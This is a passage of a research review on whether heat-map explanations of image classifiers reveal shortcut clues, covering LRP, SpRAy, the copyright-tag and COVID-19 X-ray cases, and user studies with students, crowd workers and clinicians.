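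The paper calls this control "a low bar", because a map can differ from every random one and still be wrong. A deeper difficulty is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations. For example, an image can be altered so that its heat map changes almost completely while the prediction stays the same. Tests that intervene on the network can have a related problem when either of two regions is enough for the label, as with the woodpecker's head and wing. A researcher who hides them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Hiding both at once would reveal the mistake, but a control with random weights would not.

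## Classifiers that used the wrong clue: horse photographs and chest X-rays

Once researchers know that a heat map depends on the network, they can use it to look for shortcuts, which are clues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object or disease. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same clues. The best-known example is a copyright tag on photographs of horses. Researchers found it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also did best in the 2024 removal tests on tissue slides.

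### Dividing a score among the pixels

LRP works backwards from the class score, layer by layer. It gives every unit a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides that share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Suppose two units contribute 3 and 1 to a later unit with a relevance of 8. The first receives three quarters of the relevance, or 6, and the second receives 2. In general,

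R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / total of all contributions to unit j) × R_j,

where z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, usually the value of unit i times the weight between them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

This rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they add to 0.1, and the relevance of 8 splits into 240 and −232. Adding a constant to the total makes these values smaller but loses part of the relevance. Another version treats the two signs separately, giving the positive contributions 2 times the relevance and the negative ones −1 times the relevance. Here that gives 16 and −8, which still add to 8. An LRP map therefore depends on the chosen rule, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

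### The copyright tag

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a convolutional network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method without a neural network. This method describes the edges in many small patches, measures how these descriptions deviate from 256 typical ones, and computes a weighted sum of the results. The two classifiers were almost equally good at recognizing horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with horses above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for Fisher vectors.

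For one photograph, the network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher-vector map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

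Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the convolutional network's output stayed almost the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher-vector classifier detected a horse. The first edit shows that the classifier needed the tag in that photograph, and the second shows that the tag could be enough even without a horse. These are single examples, but the average heat map for horses also highlighted the lower left corner, so the classifier used the tag regularly.

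The Fisher-vector classifier relied on surroundings for other objects too. It recognised boats by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. To measure this reliance, Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside the marked object by the average inside it. The ratio was generally higher for Fisher vectors than for the network. But a classifier can have a low ratio without recognising the whole object. For sheep, the Fisher-vector classifier used the wool's texture, which lies inside the marked area, but ignored the animal's shape. Its average precision on sheep was 49.58%, compared with 74.04% for the network.

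Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one classifier relied on the tag. The Fisher-vector method summarises eight areas of the image separately, so it can easily give a large weight to a clue that always appears in the same corner. The network had previously trained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it had useful features for recognising horses. The comparison therefore does not show that convolutional networks cannot learn to rely on such tags, and this network had a shortcut of its own.

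### Sorting heat maps in bulk

Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps by hand. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps of one class into groups. It shrinks all maps to the same size and links each one to the maps most similar to it. A table W records the links, with 1 for a linked pair and 0 for any other. A second table D lists the number of links of each map. SpRAy then computes the eigenvalues, a set of characteristic numbers, of

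L = D − W.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose three maps highlight a horse and are all linked to one another, and two maps highlight a corner and are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joined the groups, the second zero would rise to about 0.08. With real maps, researchers therefore look for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sharp jump.

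For the Fisher-vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse maps. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. SpRAy only forms the groups, so a person still has to decide whether each one shows a sensible reason for the label.

SpRAy also revealed that the convolutional network had learned to use the padding around a photograph as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already examined heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem.

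*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger collections by plotting each heat map as a point, so that people can see clusters. The method works best for clues that stay in one place. The copyright tag split into two groups because its position depended on the photograph's shape, and a tag that could appear anywhere might not form a clear group.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

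Early in the pandemic, several research teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data made the task too easy. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources would predict the label. They put together two collections of X-rays, the first similar to those used in the earlier studies.

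| Collection | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from publications and websites |
| Second | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, on each collection and tested it on both. They report AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the collection used for training, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on X-rays from the other collection. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing in one case and 60% in the other.

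The researchers had expected the second collection to contain fewer shortcuts, because all its X-rays came from one region. But 58.1% of its X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were taken from front to back, compared with 4.7% of those of patients without it. This difference alone would let a network guess the label fairly well.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler classifiers did no better at other hospitals, so the size of the network was not the cause. The gap also remained when they counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They made this check because the label might have had different meanings. X-rays in publications probably show clear signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and may include patients with healthy-looking lungs.

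They made heat maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines instead of using one black image. The baselines were training X-rays without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. In one X-ray with COVID-19, the diaphragm was the only highlighted area.

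To see which features distinguished the two groups of X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators. One made X-rays without COVID-19 look as if they came from the COVID-19 group, and the other did the reverse. Applying both in turn had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudy lungs are a real sign of the disease. But they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably gave the altered X-rays the opposite label.

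The generators learned how the two groups differ, and a classifier need not use every difference. The most direct evidence comes from X-rays that the researchers edited by hand. The paper gives the results as log odds, which correspond to these probabilities of COVID-19:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Side marker from an X-ray with COVID-19 placed on one without | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Side marker from an X-ray without COVID-19 placed on one with | 99.995% | 98.8% |
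| Shoulders moved to the top corners of an X-ray without COVID-19 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

In each case, at most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The marker was an important clue, since swapping it could move the network from near certainty to favoring neither label. It was not the only clue, because the X-ray with COVID-19 kept its label after the swap. Moving the shoulders had a measurable effect but did not come close to changing the label.

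Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that, in both collections, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the view, and the position of the patient differed between the groups. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but they inferred this from several experiments and did not measure it directly.

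These networks probably harmed few patients, if any. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed one such system, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, searched X-ray collections directly for shortcuts, using networks trained to respond to only one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate X-rays with and without COVID-19, that property is a shortcut in the collection. The study found that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but that neither was a shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. This approach needs no heat maps, but it finds only shortcuts for which someone has trained a network.

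### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew where their X-rays came from and had reason to suspect a shortcut. Without that suspicion, whether someone finds a shortcut depends partly on which images they happen to inspect. If 20% of the horse photographs have a tag, ten randomly chosen heat maps have an 89% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. If only 1% had a tag, the chance would be 10%.

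The clue also has to be visible in a heat map. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) added a small artificial defect to tissue images of one class and found that an LRP map of a single affected image could reveal it. But some clues have no clear location. In the brain scans that Akter and colleagues used, for example, earlier research had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from the choice of slice through the brain. A heat map can highlight parts of a slice, but there is no obvious way to tell from it that the choice of slice was the clue.

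In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a clue to the training images of one class. The clue was a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the clue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as relying on the clue if more than 85% of these images switched to the clue's class. It counted as normal if, for every clue, fewer than 10% switched.

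Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation could reveal the tag and the stripes when the images contained them and the researchers knew what to look for. They did worse with the blurred background. On images without the clue, the maps these methods produced did not show conclusively that a network relied on it. The maps could also highlight a clue that the network ignored. One likely reason is that tags and stripes have sharp edges, which some of these methods highlight even in networks with random weights.

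The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to decide whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable enough to use. They warned some participants about possible shortcuts. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people recognise the faulty networks. With it, there was evidence of a benefit only from TCAV, and only for visible clues. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user chooses in advance, such as a hospital tag, so the user must already suspect a clue to test for it.

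Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticised how this study compared heat maps. They tested the study's measure on ideal maps, which highlighted a stripe if the network relied on it and the object otherwise, and on maps of pure noise. On images without the stripe, the measure should be low if the maps reveal the shortcut. It was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguished them. The experiment with 200 people did not use this measure, so the criticism does not affect its result.

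Cardozo and colleagues then tested whether a computer could recognise the faulty networks. For each of three clues, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple artificial shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which kind of network had produced a single heat map. On networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. When the image belonged to the clue's class but lacked the clue, it was right 84 to 90% of the time. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that heat maps contain much information about shortcuts that people often cannot see.

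This does not yet solve the problem of unknown shortcuts, because the classifier learned from the maps of networks that relied on the same clue, although nobody described that clue to it. A hospital with one X-ray network and no idea what might be wrong with it could not train such a classifier. Janizek's advice to the Allen School was to examine many X-rays, because a network can appear to work well on a handful.

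### Heat maps as warnings at a new hospital

Hospitals might also use heat maps to warn a doctor that a particular prediction may be wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* Both networks had trained on X-rays from one US hospital. The researchers evaluated them on other X-rays from that hospital and on X-rays from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, covering up to 12 possible findings per X-ray, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.

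They first checked whether the heat maps highlighted the right place. For 520 findings at Stanford, one group of radiologists had outlined the affected area, and another had marked the single most representative point. The second group's points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The results varied greatly between findings. DenseNet-121's maps located an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the training hospital, but a thickened lining of the lung in only 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

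A poorly placed map could still be a useful warning if it appeared mostly with wrong predictions. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the highlight on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers).

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the highlight, the enrichment is 1.5. They then measured how well enrichment separated correct findings from false alarms, where the network reported a finding the patient did not have. For comparison, they also tested the network's confidence, which is the distance between its score and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table gives the AUCs for DenseNet-121. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used confidence and how much the network's output changed when the X-ray was mirrored.

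| Site | Confidence | Enrichment | Effect of adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

Enrichment changed the transformer's AUC by less than 0.005 at every site. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network.

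In Hanoi, enrichment was informative on its own, but adding it made DenseNet-121's detector worse. At the training hospital, predictions whose maps concentrated more on the chest were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat such maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, predictions with such maps were more often right. Retraining the detector on labelled X-rays from Hanoi corrected this mistake but brought no clear gain.

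The reversal probably comes more from the mix of findings than from the maps themselves. For example, the maps for an enlarged heart might always concentrate on the chest. If most reports of an enlarged heart were wrong at one hospital and right at another, concentrated maps would usually accompany wrong reports at the first and correct reports at the second, even if the network treated each heart in the same way. Within single findings, enrichment was nearly useless for telling correct reports from wrong ones at both the training hospital and the Hanoi hospitals.

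False alarms can also have convincing maps. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map shows where the positive evidence in the class score is, and for a confident false alarm that evidence is strong and usually in the chest, as it is for a correct finding.

Enrichment is a crude summary, however, because it would fall if the network relied on a side marker outside the chest, but not if it mistook a harmless shadow in the lung for a tumour. A radiologist looking at the map might notice the second mistake, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this. The labels at the training hospital also came from an automatic search of radiology reports, so some of the detections counted as false alarms there were probably correct.

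The network's confidence was a modest guide to which findings were wrong, but a more dependable one than enrichment. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were wrong. This fell to 42.1% in the half with the highest confidence and 50.3% in the half with the highest enrichment. At Stanford, the threshold for reporting a finding was a larger problem. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked X-rays with fluid well above those without. After the researchers retrained the detector on local labels, enrichment helped to find missed diagnoses at Stanford, raising the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But they recommend that hospitals with labelled X-rays use the labels to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores instead.

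## Experiments in which people rely on the explanations

Chapagai and colleagues used a computer to test whether heat maps could warn of errors. A person looking at the same map might notice more, or the map might mislead them. Experiments with students, crowd workers and clinicians have produced very different results.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a faulty classifier to see whether people would notice. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

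The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME. LIME approximates the classifier near one photograph by a weighted sum over patches and shows the patches that matter most.

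| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped the students identify the snow, although no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't include a reliable classifier. Students who had become suspicious of all classifiers would have given the same answers.

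Ribeiro and colleagues planted the snow clue deliberately, though people often retell the experiment as an accidental discovery. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from a US military communications association, Gunning says that scientists "discovered" the reliance on snow with an attention mechanism, but the experiment used LIME, which is not an attention mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise a simple, visible clue when asked how the classifier works. Finding a fault that nobody suspects is harder, as the study of dog-breed classifiers by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues showed.

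### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of both right and wrong predictions. It compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 people in total. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps; BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with stored examples, and ProtoTree arranges these comparisons in a decision tree. Most of the studies used bird species, which few participants would know, and hid the names of the predicted species so that people had to rely on the explanations.

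In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task and 25% in the second. The table gives the results for birds. The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly.

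| Method | Right predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Correct label chosen from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Weighting right and wrong predictions equally, they judged 52.6% correctly with Grad-CAM and 59.8% with ProtoPNet. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, meaning that an explanation leads people to believe the prediction it accompanies. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. Some participants may instead have assumed from the start that a computer is usually right.

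The distinction task reduces this problem, since people have to choose between several explanations. With Grad-CAM, they did well when the network was right. When it was wrong, they chose the correct label only 26.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When asked which label the network had chosen, they were right in 53.6% of these cases. The heat maps therefore gave people some information about what the network had predicted, but almost none about what the bird was. As with the false alarms on chest X-rays, a map can faithfully show the evidence for a wrong label.

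Another weakness of the prototype methods is that their similarity scores agree little with people's judgments. ProtoTree's scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of how similar the image parts were, and Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either. This extends Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that parts can be similar to the network for reasons a person cannot see.

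Kim and colleagues simplified both prototype methods after trial runs. They left out ProtoPNet's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, whose tree has 511 decision points, they showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class misrepresents how such classifiers reach a decision, and that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The full explanations might have given people more information, but the trial runs suggested that ProtoTree's would overwhelm them.

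### Learning to predict the classifier

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested people's understanding this way. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heat maps, so they couldn't read the answers off the maps.

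The researchers recruited 1,150 people and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after removing uncooperative participants. Each person saw only one type of explanation. The score for usefulness is

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

combined over the three rounds. In the last round of a new wolf and husky task, for example, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers and those without explanations 62.9%, a ratio of 1.34. In this task, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused.

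| Explanation during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Covering patches in turn | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

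Heat maps helped in the first two tasks, but the map made without the classifier did not, so the benefit did not come only from people paying more attention to an image with colours on it. No method helped with the foxes. The best method depended on the task. Grad-CAM was clearly best for wolves and huskies, where the clue was a large area of snow. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad tied for best on leaves, where the clues may be as fine as veins.

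Colin and colleagues tried to find out why the maps failed on foxes. Scores on the deletion test did not predict how useful the maps were, and if anything, maps with better scores tended to be less useful. Simpler maps were somewhat more useful for wolves and huskies, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes. Most clearly, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A highlight on snow is clear enough, but a highlight on a fox's ear or a woodpecker's head does not show which feature mattered. This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation across only three pairs of classes.

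### Heat maps compared with similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with a simpler aid, similar photographs from the training set. They showed 320 people a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 chose and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map. Others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the new one, as measured by the network's features. One type of heat map came from a separate program that highlights the most noticeable object in any picture, without using the classifier.

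The researchers used everyday ImageNet photographs and, for a harder task, photographs of 120 dog breeds. The label was right in a third of the images and wrong in another third. In the rest, the researchers had added faint noise that made the network fail. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
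| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation, which finds the pixels that most raise confidence | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM. Their results with the three heat maps did not differ significantly, so a map of the network's evidence did not help them measurably more than one that ignored the network. The photographs helped, for example, when the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", because three pictures of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

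For dog breeds, similar photographs ranked near the bottom of the aids. Many of the wrong labels named a breed that looks almost the same as the right one, so the photographs made those labels more convincing. However, two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, far more than in normal use. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the noisy images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs, people with similar photographs reached 82.9% on dogs, the best result. A fixed rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 50% reached 81.1%, and people with heat maps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule. Whether an aid that encourages people to accept labels helps or harms therefore depends on how many of the labels are right.

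### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on medical professionals and published it in JAMA. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each description included a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

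Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six more patients, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

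| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not undo the harm from the biased models. With these models, accuracy was about two percentage points higher with heat maps than without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 7.2 points higher. The heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

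The maps for the biased models did contain evidence of the bias. For patients over 80, they could highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice that the highlight lay on bone, recognise low density as a sign of age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Clinicians would have had to infer much less from a sentence stating that the model rated all patients over 80 as likely to have pneumonia, but someone would have had to discover the bias before writing it.

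### User studies from 2025 and 2026

*EPIC* (2025) adds prototypes to an already trained classifier. People who saw its explanations were confident in the classifier's correct predictions on ImageNet and bird photographs but, as in earlier studies, had difficulty identifying the incorrect ones. *ProDG* (2026) generates pictures of prototypes. In a test of this method, people saw two explanations, one from the classes that the network considered most likely and one from random classes, and chose the one that better matched a photograph. On ImageNet, they chose the explanation from the likely classes significantly more often than chance. The generated pictures therefore carry information about the object, but a random class is much easier to rule out than the similar species that a classifier tends to confuse.

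Other recent experiments measure whether people can read a heat map, which they can do perfectly without knowing whether the network is right. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people to say which object in a photograph a heat map pointed to, much as Selvaraju and colleagues did for Grad-CAM. The 43 participants in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) named an object from the parts of a photograph that a heat map had left visible, then picked the clearest and most accurate map.

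People can rate explanations more highly when they come from a less accurate network. Bhusal and colleagues added a blurring step inside networks that they had trained to resist harmful changes to the image. In a study with 65 participants, people rated the gradient maps from these networks as more sufficient and trustworthy. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the blurred network classified 66.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinarily trained one. The blurred network resisted deliberate attacks better, but participants could not tell from its maps how much accuracy it had lost.

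### DARPA's findings and why the results differ

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides on DARPA's programme, reports user studies with a total of 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of them unsupervised, such as online crowd workers. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Kim and colleagues found the same preference in HIVE, where they asked participants how accurate an unexplained model would have to be for them to choose it over an explained one. On average, participants wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones, even though the explanations had been of limited help to them.

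Turek also concludes that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases. This seems to contradict HIVE and the study of clinicians. But the slides cover many kinds of systems, including self-driving cars, and give no accuracy figures for this conclusion, so they are weak evidence about heat maps. They do describe one case in which people successfully found faults. An attacker can train a classifier to make a mistake whenever an image contains a certain trigger, such as a patch of colour. With a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, users generated altered images, guessed the trigger from them and tested their guess on the classifier, whereas the clinicians had only a finished picture. As of September 2020, people with this tool did better than automated detectors alone.

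DARPA also concluded that explanations help only when the task is hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them can reduce performance. These two conclusions fit the published experiments better. In HIVE, sessions averaged 13.6 minutes with ProtoPNet and 6.9 with Grad-CAM, but people chose the right label less often with ProtoPNet.

People's knowledge of machine learning and of the subject also matters. The students who recognised the snow had learned in their courses that a classifier can rely on a misleading clue, whereas the typical HIVE participant knew only a little about machine learning. But technical knowledge does not make a heat map more informative about the object. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time and the six who used similar photographs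 76.7%, a large difference, though the sample was tiny. Knowledge of the subject can help a person reject a wrong label without any explanation, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that familiarity with a class changed accuracy by about 1 to 6%.

Predicting the classifier and judging the image can also require different information. In a study that Turek describes, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to teach them how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. A doctor deciding on treatment also needs to know when the algorithm's answer is wrong.
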